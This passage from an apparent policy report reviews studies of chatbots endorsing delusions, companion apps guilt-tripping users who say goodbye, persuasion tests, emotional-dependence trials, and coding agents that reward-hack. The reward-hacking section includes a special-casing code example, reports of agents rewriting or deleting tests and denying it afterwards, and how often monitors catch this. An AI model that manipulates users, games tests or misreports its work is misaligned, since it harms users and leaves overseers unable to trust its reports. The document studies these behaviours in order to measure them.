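|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original transcripts | 86.2% | 25.0% |
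| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B looks slightly safer than GPT-5.4 when judged only on delusion. But Qwen3.5-9B hardly ever discouraged users from hurting themselves or others, so a tester has to score protective behaviour as well as harmful behaviour.

Moore and colleagues found that models did not reliably improve with size, release date or extra reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed more delusion-related behaviour than the smaller Flash-Lite version (64.1% against 56.0%). Claude Opus 4.7 gave more romantic or otherwise relationship-building replies than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). A non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 did worst of the newer models. It showed delusion-related behaviour in about 70% of replies, and it helped with self-harm or violence in 11.6% of replies in the conversations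 that tested for this. Aquilina and colleagues also doubt that size alone explains their results, and suspect that leading developers use better training data in this area.

Both studies relied on model judges. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, the judge's safety ratings closely matched people's, but the judge in Moore and colleagues' study matched human labels only 78% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. OpenAI has since released newer models. Neither study scored mania separately. OpenAI's mental health test combines mania with delusion and psychosis in one score, so a model's score could improve even if it still encouraged a manic user's spending or sleeplessness.

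A partial remedy is to have the model assess whether the user is delusional and plan its response before replying. In Aquilina and colleagues' tests, the four open models confirmed delusions less often when they did this, but not when they assessed only distress. However, the models often assessed delusion incorrectly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of non-delusional ones. An app built on a small open model would probably need a separate, more accurate detector.

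### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Manipulation can occur in short conversations with users who are not in crisis. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a prepared goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

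Five of the six apps answered users' goodbyes with guilt, pressure or another manipulative appeal 37.4% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellbeing-focused app called Flourish, never did so in 200 attempts. This shows that a companion app can avoid such appeals, so a rule could reasonably set a strict limit on them.

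The team then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of the replies. Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines these results with how often the apps used each tactic. The shares don't add up to 100% because a reply could use several tactics and because the table omits the rarest tactic, which was to ignore the goodbye.

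| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Average further messages from the user | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says the user's departure will hurt it | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

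Every tactic kept people talking longer. The most effective was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, which kept people chatting for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. Curiosity drove that effect, while anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment explained neither effect. In a sample of people who kept chatting after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

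Users' complaints would be a poor way to find this behaviour. Users resented being made to feel guilty or being held back from leaving, but the hint made them no more likely to quit or criticise the app than a neutral goodbye did. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore keep using the hint, which is the most effective tactic.

The participants were ordinary adults in a paid study, for whom an extra minute or so is a small harm. The experiments didn't measure the effect on a lonely teenager, which could be much larger, or follow users long enough to show whether such appeals build lasting attachment. The audit is cheap and simple, though. A regulator could repeat it without the company's help and give the simulated user an age or a history of loneliness to see whether the replies change.

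### Frequency and success

Tests of persuasive ability instead measure whether a model can change people's minds when instructed to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine such studies by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards, and gave their opinion again. Finally, they could commit part of their bonus payment, for example by donating it to a campaign.

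The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the goal without mentioning those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. They scored only the policy conversations for tactics. In those, the model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when told to use them and in 8.8% when told not to deceive.

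More frequent attempts at manipulation were not reliably more successful. On public policy, the model instructed to manipulate used the tactics more than three times as often as the version without that instruction, but was no better at changing opinions or behaviour. Both versions generally did better than the cards. In the finance and health studies, the instruction to manipulate did make the model more effective on some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, and attacks on outsiders with more, but the tactics may not have caused these differences.

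De Freitas and colleagues found a similar pattern. The apps most often told users they were leaving too soon, which was one of the weakest tactics, and used the much stronger hint less than half as often. Guilt also kept people in a conversation, though it did not seem to persuade people in the Google DeepMind studies, so whether a tactic works depends on what the tester counts as success.

So a regulator needs to know both how often a model's manipulation succeeds and how often the model attempts it. A high success rate shows that the model could do damage if someone gave it a harmful goal, and a high frequency shows that users will encounter manipulation whether or not it works. Even the 8.8% figure doesn't measure true propensity, because the researchers gave the model a hidden goal it would not have in ordinary use.

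Results from one setting don't transfer well to another either. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. Akbulut and colleagues say that mental health, companionship and romance still need testing, as does the targeting of vulnerable people. The model also gave more manipulative replies to simulated participants than to real ones, which is another reason to check simulations against real conversations.

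### Choosing scenarios under the EU Code

The companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must decide which of these situations to test. They discussed this in March 2026 at a meeting of their Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the European Commission's AI Office and meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. According to CADE, they discussed how to define realistic scenarios to guide testing for harmful manipulation. These might involve chatbots, other applications or AI-generated content that spreads widely. The participants left the details to further work.

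The choice matters because a test designed around elections would miss most of the harm that occurs in private conversations. Like OpenAI's persuasion tests on GPT-4o, it would measure how far users' views shift towards a position someone else had chosen, but a user whose delusion the model endorses may hardly change their views at all. The model may also cause harm by leaving something out, such as a suggestion to call a friend or a doctor. The harm may appear only after hundreds of messages, and only in a small group of users.

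A private scenario might involve a woman who has barely slept for a week, believes her chatbot has become conscious, and says she will stop seeing her sister. Later she says goodnight. The tester would score whether the model endorses the belief, encourages her to stay in touch with her sister, suggests help, and lets her leave. The tester would repeat the conversation with a tired user who has no such belief, and again after several hundred earlier messages. The woman would represent all users in her position, since the Code's definition concerns large populations.

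Providers could also use their own records to learn which scenarios matter. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the Taskforce's next meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office discussed using information about how people use models to supplement pre-release tests. Moore and colleagues had transcripts from only 18 people, whereas the largest providers have records of conversations with hundreds of millions. With suitable privacy protections, these providers could check whether their simulated users resemble the people who come to harm.

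## Measuring emotional dependence on chatbots

A tester can tell that a chatbot is guilt-tripping a user who says goodbye by reading its reply. Emotional dependence is harder to find because it is a condition of the user and develops over weeks or months. Two users' transcripts may look identical even if, after the same warm reply, one user goes to dinner with friends and the other cancels dinner to keep chatting.

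Psychologists also disagree about what to call the condition. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but found that the evidence doesn't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Most researchers therefore measure several things that don't always change together, such as loneliness, contact with other people, distress at losing the chatbot, and use that interferes with daily life.

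Lonely people may also seek chatbots out, which can make a harmless product look harmful. Suppose that 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are lonely, and that the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. If 40% of the lonely users and 10% of the others become heavy users, half of the 160 heavy users will be lonely, compared with 14% of the 840 light users. A survey would find that heavy users were more than three times as likely to be lonely, and a careless reader would conclude that the chatbot had caused their loneliness.

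Loneliness and chatbot use probably influence each other. The article *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), written for the app maker Veisund, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more.

### Three methods

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and compare the groups afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a trial can show that a chatbot feature caused a difference between them. But trials last weeks rather than years, they rely on paid volunteers, and no ethics board would let researchers try to make vulnerable people dependent.

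A company with hundreds of millions of users can use its logs to count rare signs of distress that a trial of 1,000 people would probably miss. But it can't tell from the logs whether the chatbot caused the distress, and outsiders usually see only the totals that the company chooses to publish.

Behaviour tests score the model's replies for behaviours that might foster dependence, such as claiming to have feelings or offering itself as a substitute for friends. They are inexpensive and, unlike the other two methods, can be run before release. Because the score describes the model rather than its users, it is a useful proxy for dependence only if the behaviours it counts do make people dependent.

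### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever the participant liked), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants were supposed to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

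Participants answered four sets of questions. A short version of the UCLA loneliness scale measured how often they felt isolated or left out. The Lubben scale measured how many relatives and friends they saw and could call on for help. The team measured emotional dependence with the Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists wrote for dependence on other people and which includes signs of addiction. The last questionnaire covered problematic use of ChatGPT.

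Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, suggested that voice might initially reduce loneliness and dependence. Older accounts of the trial therefore often report a benefit that the revised version, from October 2025, does not support.

The null result shows only that these changes of voice and topic made no difference large enough to detect in a month with groups of this size. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT itself makes people lonelier or more dependent.

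The finding that attracted the most attention was that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The team randomised the voice and the topic but not the time people spent, so this finding is a correlation with the same weakness as a survey result. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not fully solve the problem, because someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

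A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), looked at ordinary users. OpenAI ran automatic classifiers over conversations on its platform to find emotional content, and the researchers surveyed users. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, more than 4,000 people answered the survey, and the heaviest users' conversations contained more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions of AI consciousness. These findings confirm that some users outside the laboratory are heavily attached, but they don't show how those users became attached.

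### Changing how much a model seeks a relationship

The strongest causal evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the model's behaviour in measured doses, much as a drug trial varies the dose of a drug. They took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and trained a "steering vector", a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding some of this vector while the model runs makes it joke, confide, claim feelings and show interest in the user:

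h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's usual activation, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The team used five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (extremely warm), where 0 leaves the model unaltered.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and came back a month later.

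People at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. The gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth session as the novelty wore off, but attachment grew. Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and this sadness rose each week. They also ended the trial more interested in having an AI companion in future. Psychologists call this pattern "wanting" without "liking", and in severe forms it is typical of addiction.

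As a check that did not rely on questionnaires, the researchers gave participants the option of saying goodbye to the model at the end, which took a little time. In the month-long trial, 44% of participants said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the model once. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness, and people were not randomised between the two trials.

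The team then classified each participant by whether wanting and liking had gone up or down. In 23% of cases, wanting rose while liking fell. That shouldn't be read as the share of people who became dependent, because everybody had to fall into one of four groups and none of the groups was for people who had hardly changed. The difference between versions of the model is more informative. The researchers express it as a number needed to harm:

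NNH = 1 / (p_exposed − p_comparison)

where each p is the share of people who show the pattern. Relationship-seeking versions gave an NNH of 23, meaning one extra case for every 23 people, or an increase of about 4 percentage points. For people who also discussed personal matters, compared with those who had neither exposure, it was 11, or about 9 points. A regulator could use a number like this to set a limit, although here "harm" means a pattern in questionnaire answers that no clinician has diagnosed.

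The month of conversations did not measurably improve wellbeing. Relationship-seeking did not affect emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social contact), although it briefly improved people's mood after each chat. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had talked to the model only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

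For training, developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when a relationship-seeking model is most appealing. Ratings collected after a month would favour it much less.

### Trials published in 2026

The main trials of 2026 were smaller and shorter than Kirk's, but they compared chatbot users with people who did not use one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants either discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot.

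By the end of the study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They spent as much time with other people as before, but had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. This narrower gap in feeling understood statistically explained much of their lower satisfaction.

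The drop is small, and the researchers had labelled this measure exploratory in advance. The comparison is also with a neutral chatbot, not with the group that had no chatbot. Still, the result suggests a plausible way for flattery to lead to dependence, and that a sycophancy test can serve as an early warning. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three styles chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

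Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for a single day, and used a browser extension to block 36 such services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The study found no significant effect on their emotional state.

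About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than companionship, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Even a businesslike assistant might therefore make people a little lonelier by giving them fewer reasons to talk to each other, and testing its tone would not reveal this effect.

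I would be wrong to treat this as settled, a cautious reader might say, and there are good grounds for caution.

Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the two-week group could earn $80 for complying. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found, and small effects that barely reach significance often shrink in replications. Giving up AI helped long-standing users more, but it made no difference how many minutes a day they had been using it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use causes the harm.

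### OpenAI's weekly estimates

Trials can't show how many people are struggling now. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of three problems in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure from the same month of about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
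|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million people. The total over a year would be higher if different people showed the signs in different weeks.

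OpenAI produced the estimates by first writing detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, which outside clinicians reviewed. The attachment guide separates healthy use from signs of an exclusive bond that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company then used a detection system to find matching conversations in its traffic.

With problems this rare, small errors in detection matter a great deal. If π is the true share of users with a problem, r the share of real cases the system catches, and f the share of other users it flags by mistake, then:

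share flagged = π × r + (1 − π) × f

In a hypothetical case, the true share is 0.05%, the system catches 90% of real cases, and it wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would then flag about 0.145% of users (0.045% + 0.1%). That is very close to OpenAI's figure for attachment, but more than two thirds of the people flagged would be false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, but it gives neither error rate, so outsiders can't correct its estimates.

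The estimates could also be too low, because the system reads only what people type and would miss a user who has stopped seeing friends but never mentions it. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused the problems they count. As OpenAI points out, mental distress exists in every society, and any product with this many users will have some who are in crisis.

OpenAI warned that its figures might change significantly as its methods and users changed, and the figures are now more than a year old. If the rates have held, every additional 100 million weekly users would add about 150,000 people to the attachment row. Policymakers would do better to require new estimates, with error rates, than to keep extrapolating from the old ones.

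### Evidence that companionship helps

Chatbots also comfort people, and some of the evidence is experimental. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that, over a week of use, people felt less lonely after talking to a companion than before, and that those who sent more messages improved more. Julian De Freitas, who led this work, has also studied the industry's faults, including in an audit he led of companion apps that try to keep users from saying goodbye. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who had three five-minute chats about emotional topics reported feeling happier at that moment than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal.

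Companies also stress these benefits. OpenAI says ChatGPT can be a supportive space where people work through their feelings and are guided towards friends, family or a professional. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for companionship behaviour, cites two further studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

The benefit tends to disappear in trials that last longer or use a tougher comparison. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with nearly 300 first-year students, led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. Students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely. Those who talked daily to a chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

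*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants, and adds that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This result weighs against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

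Studies of people who already use companions report worse outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with other people. The researchers adjusted for the 63% who didn't return, but no adjustment can fully make up for the missing responses. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 found the lowest wellbeing among users who confided most in their companions, especially those with few people to confide in. These users may well have confided more because they were already unhappy.

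Most of these findings are compatible. A conversation can lift someone's mood for an hour without changing how lonely they are a month later, and Kirk's trial found both. The short-term relief is a reason for regulators not to ban warmth in chatbots outright, particularly for people with nobody else to talk to late at night. But it is weak evidence that a product is good for its users over time, and a company that claims this should have to support it with a trial lasting at least several weeks.

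### Proxy benchmarks

Developers can't run a month-long trial before every update, so they need a quicker method. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the more realistic options. The researchers wrote a code of conduct for chatbots with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. Under the code, a model must not, among other things, flatter users, claim to have a body or feelings, present itself as a replacement for human company, or use hooks to prolong a conversation. It must also disclose that it is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a person.

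The team searched 3.2 million real messages to ChatGPT for ones that had led it to break the code. The benchmark has 969 opening messages, 322 real and 647 rewritten from real ones. It includes 3,147 checks against nine requirements, and a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, marks each check as passed or violated. Judge models from OpenAI and Google ranked the tested models almost identically.

Among the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8%. Grok 3, from 19 months earlier, had the highest, at 67.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 28.6%, while open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%. Astra and Opus 5.5 both beat Grok 4.7 on general ability, so greater capability doesn't guarantee a lower violation rate. Giving a model more time to reason didn't help either.

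A model can improve overall while getting worse on one measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly better overall than its predecessor, but it failed to disclose that it was an AI 16 percentage points more often. Failures were also more common in longer conversations. Grok 4.7 broke at least one requirement in 39% of conversations of two to five turns, compared with 32% of single messages. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the team kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed.

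Other benchmarks use more artificial prompts. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026) wrote 368 prompts for *INTIMA*, covering 31 companionship behaviours, and found that replies reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. CoMPASS simulates a user who withdraws from other people and becomes almost totally dependent, a scenario it describes as extreme by design, so it is closer to a stress test than to an estimate of ordinary behaviour.

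Nobody seems to have shown that a model's score on any of these benchmarks predicts what happens to its users. Huang and colleagues say that a violation marks a behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not demonstrated harm. Some requirements are only loosely connected to dependence. For example, a chatbot that says "we humans" breaks the code, but that wording seems unlikely to make many people see less of their friends.

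GPT-4o violated about 40% of EUDAIMONIA's checks, far fewer than the open models did, yet no other model has inspired such public devotion. GPT-4o also had far more users than those models, and ChatGPT gave it a memory, so the comparison is unfair in some ways. But memory, reach and habit all affect dependence, and a benchmark that sends single messages to a model outside its app measures none of them.

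Kirk's trial comes closest to validating these benchmarks, because it measured both the model's behaviour and its effect on people. More relationship-seeking caused more attachment up to a dose of about 0.5, which supports the general idea behind the benchmarks. But attachment fell at the highest dose, where people seemed to find the model's warmth excessive. A developer that toned down an extremely warm model could therefore improve its benchmark score while making its users more attached. The typical model released in 2025 had a dose of about 0.3, on the rising side of the curve, so reducing relationship-seeking should reduce attachment for most products.

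To validate a proxy score properly, researchers would assign several hundred people to each of perhaps ten models with widely different scores for a month or more, then check whether the scores predict distress at losing access, time with friends and problematic use. Until somebody does this, a proxy score is best used to compare a new version of a model with the old one. A developer should investigate a marked rise, but a low score doesn't justify telling a regulator that users are safe.

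### When a company withdraws a model

Dependence also makes a bad model harder to remove. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend or partner, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and the protests resumed. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people.

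OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, had made meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. But people who were already attached to GPT-4o experienced the replacement as a loss.

Protests are a poor measure of dependence, since some users preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it. But other evidence also suggests that some users become emotionally dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Laestadius and colleagues, in which users of the companion app Replika reported intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. CoMPASS cites similar grief over new model versions in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Even among Kirk's volunteers, who had used their chatbot for only four weeks, sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when they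 were about to lose access.

Zhao's trial, in which people became less lonely without AI, doesn't contradict this. Participants had to be willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week, and the most dependent users would probably have refused.

Withdrawing a model can itself harm users who depend on it. This weakens the argument that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can leave out dependence because a developer can remedy the harm by retraining or withdrawing the model. A developer that plans to retire a popular companion should give notice, offer a gradual transition, direct people to human support, and check how its most attached users are doing some weeks later.

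## Testing coding agents for reward hacking

Cheating by a coding agent can be harder to notice than flattery or clinginess in a chatbot. Users and testers can see those behaviors in the chatbot's replies, but the evidence of an agent's cheating is in the program, which many people use an agent to avoid reading. A programmer may read only their own request and the agent's report that the tests now pass.

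### Passing a test without fixing the program

Suppose a tool-hire shop charges $2 for every day an item is late, after three days' grace and up to a maximum of $30. The function that calculates the fee is broken, so the owner asks an agent to fix it and make these tests pass:

```python
assert late_fee(2) == 0
assert late_fee(10) == 14
assert late_fee(40) == 30
```

An honest repair follows the shop's rule:

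```python
def late_fee(days):
    return min(30, 2 * max(0, days - 3))
```

An agent that has already failed several times may submit this instead:

```python
def late_fee(days):
    if days == 10:
        return 14
    if days == 40:
        return 30
    return 0
```

Both versions pass all three tests, but the second charges nothing to a customer who is 12 days late and owes $18. With 200 such returns a month, the shop would lose $3,600 monthly without seeing an error message. Programmers call this special-casing. It is harder to find than an ordinary bug because a programmer who suspected a fault would run the tests first, and they would all pass.

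Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model, released in February 2025, occasionally returned the values that tests expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests to match its own output. It usually tried several general solutions first and resorted to special cases when those failed, for example because the tests had conflicting requirements. It often, but not always, left a comment in the code acknowledging the special case.

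Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing missed it because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after repeated failures in long programming tasks. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic later screened the model's written reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts and found no reward hacking, so a developer relying on that screen would also have missed the problem. The company reduced the behaviour before launch but did not eliminate it.

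Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ASL-2 safety standard after judging the model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for ASL-3, the next level up. ASL-3 applied to models that could, for example, significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic based the decision on tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and autonomy, so a version that faked test results twice as often when coding would presumably have received the same rating. Anthropic looked for this behaviour, disclosed it and partly fixed it, although its capability thresholds did not require it to do so.

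### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

A tester can measure the tendency directly by setting a task that nobody can complete honestly. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took problems from two established coding benchmarks and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In the hire shop example, the altered test might require a fee of $15 for ten days when the fee under the instructions is still $14, so a correct program fails. The prompt tells the agent to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass is cheating and the ideal score is 0%.

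The benchmark alters tests either by changing a single expected value or by keeping the original test and adding a second that contradicts it. Some tasks are short, self-contained problems, and the rest come from real software projects with many files.

Scoring needs no human judgement, which makes the method cheap and hard to dispute. But a model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that never tried, so a low rate may partly reflect a lack of skill. The rate also describes broken tasks rather than ordinary work. Suppose that 5% of a company's tasks contain a faulty test, and that the model cheats on 54% of those and on nothing else:

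0.05 × 0.54 = 2.7%

A company that gave the agent 200 tasks a week would still receive about five false reports of success, without knowing which five.

Prompt wording can change the cheating rate more than the choice of model does. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. Performance on the unmodified problems did not differ significantly across the four prompts that Zhong and colleagues compared. On the larger projects, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

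The published scores come from the strict prompts. Most customers probably write prompts closer to the loose ones, so a regulator who wants to know what customers experience should ask for scores from both.

Giving the agent an acceptable way to give up also reduces cheating in some models. When agents could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, which is consistent with Anthropic's observation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated after failing.

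### Hidden tests

Testers can also hide some tests from the agent. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered agents' scores on ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores and stopped models that cheat mainly by rewriting tests, but it didn't prevent special-casing.

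A hidden test works only if it checks something the visible tests don't. The shop's fake function gives the right answer for zero, one or three days, so it would pass hidden tests on those values but fail one on 12 days. Testers can compare the share of tasks on which an agent passes the visible tests with the share on which it also passes the hidden ones. If the figures are 95% and 80%, the 15-point gap includes both cheating and honest mistakes, and someone has to read the programs that failed only the hidden tests to separate them.

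Hidden tests can't detect when an agent finds a correct answer instead of working it out. Many benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, and the fixes are often public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, used an agent to audit how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved problems from one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions. Its scores dropped sharply when Jain's team blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access. The retrieved code works, but the original scores overstate the model's ability to fix new bugs.

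### Transcripts, confessions and complaints

A transcript records each command the agent ran and, for some models, its written reasoning. People can read only a sample of transcripts, so developers use language models as monitors. Zhong and colleagues tested such monitors on transcripts known to contain cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheats on short problems but only 42 to 65% on larger projects, which are closer to commercial work.

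A developer who reports the share of runs flagged by a monitor as the cheating rate will usually understate it, but these detection rates allow a rough correction. If a monitor flags 10% of an agent's runs, raises no false alarms and catches between 42% and 65% of cheats, the true cheating rate is between 15% and 24%.

Asking the model about cheating is less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored leading models on hacking exercises with rules limiting what they could do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluation group METR, reports that models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's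 scoring code or subverted the task, yet disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

Written reasoning is also incomplete. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet exam questions containing clues to the answer, including one that imitated a flaw in the grading. When that clue changed the model's answer, the model never mentioned the flaw in its reasoning. AISI similarly found that models often cheated without any written reasoning about it. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

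Reports from real use cover tasks that testers would not think of. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". But people only report the cheating they notice, and code that passes by special-casing the tests is hard to notice. An AI company can instead search its own staff's use of a model, as Anthropic does, although this shows how engineers at an AI company work, not how someone like a shop owner does.

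### Rates for older and newer models

The figures below come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are Anthropic's, as reported in an online summary called *Reward Hacking*. The latest figures come from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which used short ImpossibleBench problems with an explicit rule against special-casing.

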